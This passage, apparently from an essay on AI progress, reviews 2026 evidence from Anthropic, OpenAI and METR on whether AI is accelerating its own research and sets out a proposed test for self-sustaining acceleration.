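Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published enough in September 2026 to choose between rows like these. Anthropic's main figure is the share of the work that AI leads. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and messages and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. These ratings can show automation spreading, but not how much additional research it produces or how much the software improves as a result.

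OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring research activity. By August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, and that it is uncertain how easily counted outputs, such as code, relate to research progress. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

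OpenAI also came close to running an accidental experiment when it restricted work with its Astra model on 7 August for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to that class of models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. The episode shows how quickly a company can redirect its chips. Estimating returns from it would also require measuring how much the restrictions slowed OpenAI's software progress, which the company did not report.

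Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, the result describes the growth of research effort, which is only one of the numbers needed to find r.

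METR's investigators saw more of the necessary data. Over eleven weeks at Anthropic, they reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is a reason to expect faster progress in the near future, but r can be below one without an obvious bottleneck. At r = 0.9, each doubling takes only 8% longer than the last, and a growing supply of chips could easily hide the slowdown.

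Better tests of AI ability would help, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's time-horizon test, for example, has no tasks that take people longer than 16 hours, so it can't reliably measure systems that can do longer ones.

### Testing for self-sustaining acceleration

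Cunningham and colleagues propose a way for companies to test, before AI does all the research, whether AI systems are good enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, training computation or other outside inputs. They roughly estimate that AI's productivity gain was about 9% per index point, below the required 15%. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI had not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

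The test is more practical than waiting for shorter doublings, because a company can repeat it with each new model. Its weak point is that it relies on engineers' own reports to estimate how much AI helps. If the true gain were about 1.7 times the estimate, it would be enough to sustain acceleration. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists behind the test, call the calculation very loose in a note for METR (2026). They think the most uncertain part of the model is how better AI affects the speed of algorithmic progress, and they have listed the data they would like laboratories to release.

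Even if the test is passed, shortages of data or computing power could still end the acceleration. But Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any such bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
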